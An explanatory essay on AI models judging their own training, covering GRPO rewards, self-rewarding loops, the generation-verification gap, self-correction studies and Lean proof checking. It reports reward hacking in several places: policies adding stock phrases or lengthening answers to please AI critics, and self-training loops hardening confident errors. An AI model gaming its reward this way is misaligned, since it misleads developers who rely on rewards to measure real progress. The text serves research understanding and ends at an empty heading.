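# How reliable AI models are as critics of their own training

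## What does it mean for an AI model to supervise its own training?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece. Its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network, determine a probability for every possible next piece, and the program draws one according to those probabilities. Developers first train the network to predict text from a very large collection of documents. They then train it on tasks, where the model answers questions, something scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

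People used to supply most of these scores, directly or through a second model trained on their choices. Human judgement is slow and expensive, and on some hard problems it is no longer good enough to tell a better answer from a worse one. Developers have therefore handed much of the scoring to programs and AI models, including, in some cases, the model being trained. Researchers use the word "self" loosely. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) count a loop as self-improvement if it runs without continuous human supervision and each round builds on the last, even if a separate critic or teacher model takes part. But it matters whether the judge is a separate model. When the producer of the answers and their judge share the same weights, their biases correlate, as Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, so the judge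 may miss the mistakes that the producer tends to make.

### One turn of the loop

The model being trained is called the *policy* in its role of answering questions. In each round of training, the policy generates several answers to the same question, which differ because it samples them at random. Either a *checker* or a *critic* then judges each answer. A checker is a program that applies fixed rules, such as a test suite or a proof checker. A critic is an AI model that reads the answer and gives a verdict, and it can be a separate model or the policy itself. The verdict becomes a number, the *reward*, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights to increase it. The changed policy then answers the next batch of questions.

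Much of today's training on reasoning tasks is reinforcement learning with an algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The older standard method needed a second large network to estimate what reward to expect on a given question. GRPO takes that expectation from the group of answers itself:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

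Suppose the policy gives eight answers to an arithmetic problem, two of them correct. A perfect checker gives the correct answers a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If the checker is replaced with a critic that also accepts one of the wrong answers, the average rises to 0.375, the standard deviation rises to 0.484, and all eight scores change.

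| Answers | Score with faultless verdicts | Score if the critic accepts one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct answers | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| The wrong answer that the critic accepts | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Five other wrong answers | −0.58 | −0.77 |

The algorithm now pushes the policy towards the wrong answer just as strongly as towards each correct one. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. This often happens when a question is much too easy or much too hard.

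A positive score raises the probability of an answer and a negative score lowers it. In the basic version of GRPO, every piece of text in an answer gets the whole answer's score, so a faulty step in an answer with a positive score also becomes more probable. Two mechanisms limit how much the policy changes. The first removes the incentive to move a probability further once it has shifted a set distance from its value when the policy generated the answers. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a *reference model*, usually an earlier copy of itself.

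This arithmetic doesn't test whether the reward is right. *DeepSeekMath* notes that training algorithms rely completely on the reward signal, although nobody can guarantee that it is correct on complex tasks. Its example is PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators carefully judged the steps of mathematical solutions, yet about 20% of the labels are wrong.

The loop also works only with what the policy already produces. In the same experiments, after reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-weight model, the correct answer was more often the most common one among many samples, but the share of problems with at least one correct sample did not increase. This is one early result on a small model, but it is consistent with how this kind of training redistributes probability among answers that appear in the samples.

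*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the size of a full-scale training loop. At each of 10,400 steps, the model R1-Zero gave 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and fixed rules judged all of the roughly 5.3 million answers. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A second method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs no numerical scores during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. The update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, both relative to a frozen reference model, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues had human preferences in mind, but the procedure is the same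 when a critic labels the pairs. A developer with eight scored answers might pair the best with the worst and drop the other six.

### Errors and how to count them

A critic's verdict is right if it matches the *ground truth*, the correct verdict on an answer, which somebody has to establish independently of the critic. Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers* that even for a sum, the designer chooses what counts as correct, and that a correct final number that rests on a flawed argument should fail if the aim is valid reasoning.

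A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the critic or checker accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct answer that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. A critic that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones therefore has a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 30%. Its *discrimination* (J) is the acceptance rate on correct answers minus the acceptance rate on wrong ones, which is 0.6 in this example. A critic that accepts everything or decides by coin toss has a J of zero.

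*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. It requires no intention. If a critic gives higher marks to longer answers, the longer samples in each group score above the average, the update makes them more likely, and the next turn starts from a wordier policy. An *exploitable error* is a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger reliably in this way. Random errors are not exploitable because they follow no pattern that the policy could learn.

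### Four sources for the verdict

Chen and colleagues rank the available signals from most to least reliable: formal proof checking, code execution and similar tests, AI critics, and the model's own confidence. Less reliable signals cover a wider range of tasks. In the literature they surveyed, stronger signals were also associated with stronger demonstrated self-improvement, though they present this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

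A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic, so people don't need to judge the proofs themselves. Someone still has to put the problem into formal language, and Gupta and Joshi stress that Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. The method covers formalised mathematics and software properties that engineers can write down exactly, which are a small part of what people use language models for.

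Many more tasks allow a program to compare an answer with something that people prepared in advance. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two standard cases. For mathematics problems with a definite result, the model has to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a rule compares it with the answer key. For programming problems, a compiler runs the code against test cases. Once people have written the key or the tests, they can be used to check any number of answers. DeepSeek's engineers regard such rules as resistant to manipulation, and for R1-Zero they chose not to use learned reward models on reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking of those models in large runs. Rule-based checks can still give wrong results. A checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and a program can pass every test and still be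 wrong.

An AI critic can judge anything that fits into its input, such as an essay, a medical explanation or a refusal. Sometimes it has a correct solution to compare with. A critic that receives only the question and the answer is called a *reference-free critic*, and DeepSeek-V3's training relied on one for tasks such as creative writing. Some critics choose between two answers, and others score a single answer against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. People contribute the criteria, the example judgements used to train the critic, or both. In a common variant, the critic labels a large set of comparisons, developers train a smaller, faster *reward model* to predict those labels, and the reward model scores the policy's answers.

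DeepSeek took several precautions when it used such a signal to train the final version of R1. To teach general helpfulness, it had its earlier model V3 compare pairs of responses. V3 judged each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled, because AI critics tend to favour a response for its position in the pair. The engineers kept only pairs with a clear difference in average score, and they balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the set. They then trained a reward model on the remaining 66,000 pairs. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

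At the bottom of the ranking the policy supplies its own signal without reading its answers as a critic would. A *majority-vote reward* pays each answer for agreeing with the most common answer in its group: if five of eight samples arrive at 42, those five receive a reward of 1. Another version uses the probability that the model assigned to its own text. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward is

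r(y | x) = log π(y | x),

the logarithm of the probability that the current policy π gives to answer y on question x. Such loops need nothing from people except questions. Majority voting works only where answers are short enough to compare, while the log-probability exists for any text at all. Both reward what the model already finds plausible, which helps where plausible and correct coincide. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* points to earlier experiments in which raw log-probabilities outdid trained reward models on reasoning tasks. Where the two come apart, the loop strengthens confident mistakes, and some loops of this kind have collapsed.

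### From human labels to a model that grades itself

Developers of chat assistants first used AI feedback to replace some of the human labels in training. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic described one such method in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to make an assistant less harmful without asking people to label harmful outputs, so they wrote 16 short principles and used them in two stages. In the first, a model answered prompts that people or a model had written to provoke harmful replies, then criticised its own reply using one of the principles and rewrote it. The researchers then trained a model on the revisions. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised replies were generally less harmful.

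In the second stage, a separate feedback model received two replies to the same prompt, along with one of the principles, and indicated which reply was less harmful. The researchers combined the resulting 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used that model's output as the reward. People still wrote the principles, labelled helpfulness and judged the outcome. Crowdworkers compared the finished models in conversation and found the new ones clearly less harmful than those that had learned from human feedback. When training went on too long, the policy became too harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. These phrases are an early and fairly mild case of reward hacking against an AI critic.

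A little over a year later, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, gave both roles to one model. They trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. A model had written the judgements in the second set, and the researchers kept those whose rankings agreed with human rankings. The resulting model, M1, then helped make its own training data. A fixed model wrote new prompts, and M1 wrote four answers to each. M1 then scored every answer three times from 0 to 5 on relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the researchers averaged the scores. They paired the best and worst answers to each prompt for DPO and discarded ties. Training on 3,964 such pairs produced M2, which repeated the process to make 6,942 pairs for M3. The training used the model's own scores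 in only two of the three iterations that Yuan and colleagues count, because the first was ordinary training on the seed data.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, M1 won 9.94% of the comparisons, M2 15.38% and M3 20.44%. In the ICML version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues added a fourth model, which reached 22.97%. This gain was half the previous one, and they expected the improvement to level off. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings of answer pairs 81.7% of the time at M3, up from 78.7% at M1. Training on seed judgements filtered by human rankings had earlier raised agreement much more, from 65.1% to 78.7%. The wording of the instructions mattered even more. With a different five-point scale, the model that had not yet seen the seed judgements agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs.

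It is hard to tell from these numbers how much the answers improved, because one AI judge supplied the reward and another measured success. A third, Claude 2, helped decide when to stop each round of training. If AI judges share a preference, training can satisfy it without making the answers more useful to people. The obvious candidate is a preference for longer answers. The average answer grew from 1,092 characters for M1 to 2,552 for M3, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers are known to receive higher estimates of quality.

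The tests with answer keys show no comparable gain. Between M1 and M3, the score fell from 60.27 to 57.70 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 57.51 to 53.13 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, stayed at about 69.3. The training prompts had little to do with such tests, and Yuan and colleagues did not expect progress there. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves judged, as GPT-4 had, that later models beat the baseline by more. The study is fair evidence that the model learned to write answers that readers and AI judges prefer, at least for a few rounds, but it provides no evidence that the model became more often right.

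### What changes during training, and what stays fixed

In Constitutional AI, the preference model stayed fixed while the policy trained against it. A fixed critic makes rewards from the first and last days of training comparable. But after enough steps, the policy writes answers unlike any in the critic's training data, and the critic's accuracy on the old answers is no longer a good guide to its accuracy on the new ones.

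One remedy is to let the critic change with the policy. The DeepSeek researchers did this in *DeepSeekMath* by periodically retraining the reward model on fresh samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data, and got better results, mostly in the first round. In the self-rewarding loop, the critic changes automatically because the policy is also the judge. A rising average reward may then come from better answers or from a more lenient critic, and only a measurement from outside the loop can separate the two. People still defined what a good answer was in the self-rewarding loop, through five criteria that M3 used to score its answers just as M1 had.

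A loop can go further and revise its own criteria, for instance when a research agent rewrites the rubric that will score its next report. Chen and colleagues' main distinction is between bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, where it also changes the standard or the process of improvement and no fixed reference point remains. An open-ended loop can report steady progress while its goal drifts away from anything its designers wanted, and its internal measurements may give no sign of the drift. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study the bounded case, in which an automatic signal drives the training while people audit the outcome and decide whether to release the model.

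## When is checking an answer easier than producing it?

A model that judges its own answers gets no information from outside, so it isn't obvious that training on its verdicts should help. The usual explanation is that recognising a good answer can take less work than producing one. In a small Sudoku, for example, a player fills a 4×4 grid so that every row, column and 2×2 block contains each of the numbers 1 to 4 once. Finding the solution may require searching through many combinations. Checking a filled-in grid only requires inspecting the four rows, four columns and four blocks, and confirming that the starting numbers are unchanged. A model that solves such a puzzle in one out of ten attempts could write 50 grids, keep those that pass the check, and train on them.

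Checking the date of a minor treaty relies on the same memory as recalling it. The date has no internal structure to inspect, and 14 March looks as plausible as 9 May, so a model that doesn't remember it has little to go on when judging a proposed date.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this intuition into a quantity, the *generation-verification gap*. Let f be the model that answers and g the model that judges. Q(f) is the expected quality of f's answers according to the ground truth, which for problems with a definite result is simply the share of correct answers. The critic's verdict on answer y to question x becomes a weight w, in the simplest case 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives a reweighted model f′:

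f′(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(x, y)

gap(f, g) = Q(f′) − Q(f)

When a model supervises itself, f and g are the same.

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly in 40 of 100 samples, and its critic accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The critic accepts 36 correct answers and 18 wrong ones. Of the 54 that remain, 66.7% are correct, so the gap is 26.7 percentage points. If p is the share of correct answers before selection and J is the critic's discrimination, the same arithmetic gives a general formula for critics that accept or reject:

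gap = p · (1 − p) · J ÷ (share of answers accepted)

A critic with a J of zero doesn't change accuracy, and one with a negative J lowers it. If p is zero, even a perfect critic has no correct answers to select. The gap also shrinks as p approaches 1: the same critic adds only 3.3 points for a policy that is right 95% of the time. Song and colleagues therefore also use a *relative gap*, which divides the gap on each question by the improvement still possible there. The relative gap is 44% in the earlier example and 66% in this one.

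The gap measures only the benefit of selecting better answers, which training must still transfer to the policy. A model's improvement after training can differ from its gap. In one experiment, two models improved by more than their gap in the first round of training because they had learned to put their answers in the required format.

### How the gap varies with size and task

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from open models of the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had a model judge each answer once. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from judging under nearly every prompting method, although they could solve some of the problems. When the models explained their reasoning and then gave a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computing used to pre-train them. The absolute gap did not, which fits the formula, since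 stronger models leave fewer errors to remove. When one model judged another's answers, the gap was wider with a stronger judge and narrower with a stronger answering model.

The results differed greatly between trivia and Sudoku. The trivia test used 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and the Sudoku test used 288 puzzles on a 4×4 grid.

| Qwen-2 model | Trivia: correct before selection | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: correct before selection | Sudoku: gap |
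|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion weights | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion weights | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

On trivia, selection hardly helped models of any size. On Sudoku, it nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy but didn't help the others. So a task can be easy to check in principle but too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in their training data but few checked Sudokus. The trivia and Sudoku results in the table aren't strictly comparable, because the trivia verdicts came from the probability of the word "Correct" and the Sudoku verdicts from written reasoning.

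The gap doesn't last if a model keeps training on answers it has accepted. In Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights, trained this way on GSM8K, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds and lasted no longer in the larger models than in the smaller ones. According to the formula, the gap closes when all samples for a question are right or all are wrong, or when the critic can no longer tell correct answers from wrong ones. The answers also became less varied. The 7-billion-weight model became more likely to produce a correct answer in a handful of samples but less likely to produce one in a large batch, possibly because it rejects rare correct answers and so seldom produces them in later rounds. DeepSeek later tried to keep the gap open in DeepSeekMath-V2 by training the critic further as the policy improved.

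### Recognising a fact and recalling it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a gap between recognising facts and producing them, although the trivia result suggests there is none. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on paraphrases of them. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

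The same pattern appeared in commercial models. GPT 5.4 was right half of the time when asked for the final scores of NBA games from around 2013. It accepted the correct score in 80% of cases and rejected an altered one in 88%, a discrimination of 0.68. More reasoning effort did not close the gap, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements. Winning lottery numbers get little lasting coverage, and the models had not fully mastered both recall and recognition of them for any year.

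The discrimination of 0.68 doesn't measure the benefit available to self-training, because Davidson and colleagues mainly tested candidate answers that came from outside the model. In self-training the wrong answers are the model's own, and the faulty association that produced an answer may also lead the model to approve it. A model that rejects an altered basketball score may still accept a score it misremembered. This may explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia, although the two studies also used different models and questions, and neither tested the explanation directly.

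Models can also accept outdated answers. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to a fact in the training text, the models switched to the new answer but still accepted the old one, so a critic with this flaw would approve both. Commercial models showed a weaker form of the error with music charts. They were more likely to reject a random top-ten song than one that had held the position in question a week earlier or later.

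### Sharpening what the model already favours

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how self-training can help even though it creates no information. Through a mechanism they call *sharpening*, training concentrates probability on answers that the model already rates highly. Their mathematical analysis uses the simplest rating, the log-probability that the original model gives to a complete answer. A model can easily compute this for a given answer, but finding the most likely of all possible answers is much harder, and in the worst case no efficient method is known. Ordinary sampling may rarely produce that answer, so it can remain hidden knowledge in the model's weights.

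Reinforcement learning on this reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model π, has an exact solution:

π_new(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

Suppose a model gives three possible answers to a question probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With β = 0.5 the exponent is 3, and after rescaling the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. As β approaches zero, the first answer's probability approaches 100%. At β = 0.5, the model's accuracy on the question rises from 50% to 78% if the first answer is right and falls from 30% to 17% if the second is right, but the average reward rises in both cases.

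Sharpening also needs the most likely answer to appear among the samples. Huang and colleagues measure how hard this is by the *coverage coefficient*, the average over all questions of 1 divided by the probability of the most likely answer. If that probability is one in a thousand, finding the answer takes on the order of a thousand samples. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed by any method that only samples and scores answers must grow with this coefficient. Methods that explore unusual answers can need fewer samples when the family of models has a suitable mathematical structure.

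The researchers drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest log-probability. Compared with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely piece of text at each step, this helped at least one model on every dataset, and every model on at least one dataset. They then trained some models on the selected answers. The accuracy of Microsoft's Phi3.5-Mini rose 19% above its greedy baseline on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but only 2% on GSM8K. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best point in each training run. Drawing more samples sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative or because the most likely answers were short ones that skipped the working.

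If this account is right, self-training can't supply a date that is missing from the model or correct a mistake to which the model gives most of the probability. It can still produce results that are new to a reader, because a great deal can follow from information the model already has. For example, a proof may need forty steps, each of which the model usually gets right, and a sharpened model will complete all of them more often.

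### Critique without outside information

Besides selecting among many answers, a model can use its own judgement to criticise and rewrite a single answer, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on reasoning problems. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again using the review, without being told whether the first answer was right. On GSM8K, accuracy fell in all four models.

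| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

The samples were small for every model except GPT-3.5, and GPT-4's decline was 13 questions out of 200. But accuracy also fell on a test of common-sense reasoning, from 75.8% to 41.8% for GPT-3.5. Rewording the review request didn't turn the losses into gains.

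Earlier studies had reported improvements because they used the answer key to stop revising as soon as an answer was correct. With that help, GPT-4 reached 97.5% on GSM8K. The procedure protects every correct answer from revision, so even random guesses at the remaining questions would raise the score. Huang and colleagues also tested a debate between three copies of GPT-3.5. The debate reached 83.0% after two rounds and nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

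These losses can occur even when the generation-verification gap is positive. If the critic from the earlier example checks 1,000 answers, 950 of them correct, it rejects 95 correct answers and 35 wrong ones. Discarding all 130 would leave a set that is 98.3% correct. If the model instead rewrites them and gets half of the new versions right, overall accuracy drops from 95% to 92%. Rewriting improves accuracy only if the new versions are right more often than the rejected answers were, which in this case was 73% of the time. Revision therefore helps a strong policy only if the critic is very accurate.

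The models in this study are three years old, and developers have since trained models specifically to check their own work while they reason. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but the arithmetic of rejected answers still applies.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, studied what happens when a model repeatedly revises the same answer. He ran 144 sequences of ten rounds on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with tasks in arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of the sequences, the model relied only on self-critique. The other half included one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a fact check. He mainly measured edit distance, which is how much the text changed between successive versions.

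Without a check, this distance fell by 55%, from 0.193 in rounds one and two to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The decline ranged from 37% for Gemini to 84% for Claude. After the check, the distance rose by 28%, from 0.148 to 0.190. DeVilling interprets this as a stalled process moving again, but the increase doesn't show that the answers improved. He reports no gain in accuracy for the checked sequences, and new material in the prompt would likely change the text whether or not it improved the answer.

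The decline in editing is ambiguous too, because a model would also stop changing an answer that was already good. The accuracy results are more informative. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly in the unchecked sequences, so the rewriting didn't fix the errors. However, the models had instructions not to add new information outside the checking step, which would itself encourage repetition. The study suggests that repeated self-critique stops producing improvements, but it has a single author and covers only three small models. It also leaves open how much one outside check helps.

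### What the guarantees for self-rewarding cover

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* gives a mathematical argument that repeated self-rewarding should work, despite this discouraging evidence. It analyses a loop in which the policy's log-probabilities serve as rewards. In each round, the policy samples n pairs of answers, and an update similar to DPO moves it towards the more probable answer in each pair. The new policy then supplies the rewards for the next round.

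The central theorem concerns the share of questions on which the final policy gives its own likeliest answer a probability of 1 − δ or less, where δ is a small number. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it states that after T rounds

share ≲ 1 ÷ (γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ₀ ÷ (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here κ₀ is the coverage coefficient of the initial model, which is large when the model spreads its probability thinly. The theorem rests on three main assumptions. First, the family of models available to training must contain the ideal result of the update. Second, the most likely answer must have a probability of at least c for every question in every round. Third, the log-probability of that answer must exceed the runner-up's by at least γ. The penalty for moving away from the previous policy must also be suitably weak.

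*Why Self-Rewarding Works* concludes that the loop overcomes a poor starting point, because the term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But c is defined as the lowest confidence on any question in any round, including the start, so κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c. The second term in the square brackets is therefore never larger than the first, and repeating the loop can at most halve the bound.

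None of the theorem's assumptions involves the ground truth. The "optimal" response is the one to which the model gives the highest probability, and a poor starting point means low confidence rather than frequent error. If a model gives a wrong date a probability of 90% and the right date 10%, then for this question c is 0.9, γ is about 2.2 and κ₀ is about 1.1, all favourable values. With exact updates the wrong date always stays more likely than the right one, so the loop drives it towards certainty, and this counts as success under the theorem. The guarantee is weaker for a model that gives the right date 30% and spreads the rest over many other dates.

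The guarantee thus applies to a confidently wrong critic, but only ensures that its errors will become stable. Guaranteeing correct answers would require the further assumption that the most likely answer is usually right. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the loop that Yuan and colleagues built, where the reward came from written judgements on a five-point scale.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) finds that in reinforcement learning without ground-truth labels, rewards based on the model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers help when its initial confidence matches correctness and fail badly when it doesn't. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports early gains from majority-vote training, followed by a collapse as the model reinforced its own wrong labels. Training remained stable when the researchers removed those labels,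 but they needed the answer key to identify them.

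## What do proof checkers, tests and answer keys guarantee?

A checker can correct a model's confident mistakes because its verdict follows from fixed rules and doesn't depend on what the model finds plausible. Training that rewards a model for its own confident answers can't correct these mistakes. Researchers call training on a checker's verdicts *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. They use the term for proof checkers, programs that compare an answer with a key, and test suites, although "verifiable" means something different in each case.

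### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. It represents a theorem as a type and a proof as a term of that type (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, *AIPROVER*, 2026). In ordinary programming, types separate numbers from text, for example, and the compiler rejects a program that multiplies a number by a word. In Lean, "A and B" is the type of pairs containing a proof of A and a proof of B. "If A, then B" is the type of functions that turn any proof of A into a proof of B.

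Suppose a student wants to prove in Lean that "A and B" implies "B and A". The proof is a function that takes a pair, made up of a proof of A and a proof of B, and swaps the two parts. Lean confirms that the first part of the new pair proves B and the second proves A. If the student forgets to swap them, the types don't match and Lean rejects the proof.

The full term for a research theorem would be far too long for a person to write by hand. Authors instead write *tactics*, commands such as "simplify this expression" or "argue by induction", which Lean runs to build the term. The tactic software is large and can contain bugs, so a much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks the finished term step by step against the rules of the logic. If a faulty tactic builds an invalid term, the kernel rejects it. Users have to trust the kernel, but not the tactics or the author of the proof.

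A proof checker's kernel suits a training loop well because it checks only the proof term. Its verdict isn't affected if the policy writes mostly nonsense, as it may early in training, or has picked up bad habits from earlier rewards, as it may have later. The kernel also needs no reference solution. With respect to the formal statement, its false positive rate is zero unless the kernel has a bug or the proof relies on contradictory axioms. A rejection is less informative, because the kernel rejects a forty-step proof with a single gap just as it rejects gibberish, and a failed attempt doesn't show that the statement is false.

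### Practising on imperfect translations

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2025, gets its reward from Lean. Mathematicians have formalised far fewer problems than reinforcement learning can use, so DeepMind had a language model translate problems from ordinary prose into millions of formal Lean statements. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each one and learned from those that Lean accepted. For especially hard problems, it also trained on many variants of the problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry.

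An automatic translator makes mistakes when it turns problems into formal statements, but most of them do little harm in this kind of training loop. For example, the formal version of a problem about positive whole numbers might also allow zero. Whether the new statement is true or false, the policy can try to prove or disprove it, and it earns a reward only for a valid argument about that statement.

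In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) ask a model to write some properties of a program that should hold and others that should fail. Their prover can settle each one by proving either the property or its negation. The accepted proof determines whether the property is labeled true or false, whatever the model intended, so a property that unexpectedly fails is still a usable exercise.

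Some mistranslated statements are poor training problems. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and the policy gets its reward by finding the contradiction. If the policy can neither prove nor refute a statement, every attempt gets a reward of zero and the policy learns nothing.

Translation errors matter much more for a claim about the original problem. For the Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, since a proof of an easier version would not have counted. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a translation error that nobody noticed until Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the formal version of Problem 124 in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal statement was weaker than the question Erdős had in mind. The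 proof was valid and could have served as a training example, but it didn't settle his question.

### How often formal statements miss their meaning

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of formal problems that developers use to test provers: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. They wrote programs that search Lean statements for typical mistakes and ran them on 13 released versions of these collections, with 10,318 problems in total. The programs reported 4,833 findings and mechanically proved the fault in 398 of them, for example by giving a counterexample or showing that nothing satisfies the assumptions.

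Many of the findings concern arithmetic. Lean's operations always return a value, so 2 ÷ 0 is 0, and so is 2 − 3 if the numbers are natural numbers. A translation that looks right can therefore mean something else. Other statements lack a condition or contain an impossible one. A ProofNet exercise from a linear algebra textbook omits the requirement that a space be finite-dimensional. An early version of a CombiBench problem included a condition that nothing could satisfy, so it had a trivial proof by contradiction.

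Neither total is an error rate, because the 13 versions include several copies of the same problems and most of the 4,833 findings are warnings that may be false alarms. On ProverBench, a language model that reviewed the warnings dismissed 35% of them without discarding any confirmed defects. ProverBench also accounts for 208 of the 398 proven faults, and it is the only collection where the programs found unsound axioms, 199 of them. The programs also miss faults, because they can't detect when a well-formed statement expresses the wrong problem.

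Faulty statements can lower or raise a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven faults and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the original problems, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected problems and the other solved two. Weakened statements raise scores instead. The provers had lower success rates on a version of ProofNet in which people had repaired such statements.

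No program can mechanically check whether a formal statement matches a problem written in prose, so someone has to judge, and in a large training loop an AI model usually does. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested how well models do this on 92 problems with known labels, asking about six types of error in each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real. A reviewer can use such a model to decide what to read first, but its verdict alone is not enough.

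Producing a faithful statement is also hard. Jana and colleagues cite ShadowBench, a test with research-level mathematics, on which the best system wrote Lean code that compiled for 61.8% of the statements but had the intended meaning for only 11.2%. When they train a translator, they give a reward of 0.30 for a complete proof that Lean accepts but that proves the wrong theorem, and more than 0.90 for a proof of the right one.

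Translation is improving quickly, though. Zhang (2025), who formalised two convergence theorems in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, judged in November 2025 that language models could not yet translate theorem statements reliably. In 2026, Jana and colleagues tested the coding assistant Claude Code on theorems that had no public version in Lean. Within four attempts, it translated 41.9% of them faithfully, and 79.8% with the help of the researchers' system.

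Some of the higher scores in this field call for caution. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which describes a 560-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Meituan, reports translation success rates between 97% and 100% on seven benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem. An AI judge decided whether the translations kept their meaning, and the developers had used the same kind of judge to select training examples. The scores therefore partly reflect how well the model had learned to satisfy this kind of judge.

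Automatic translation also weakens the guarantee when Lean checks ordinary answers. Gupta and Joshi report 84.5% precision for a system that translates a model's answer into a formal claim and then proves it. About 15% of the answers it accepted were therefore wrong, presumably because the formal claim didn't match the question. The reward in such a system can be wrong even when the kernel checks the proof correctly.

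### Loopholes around the kernel

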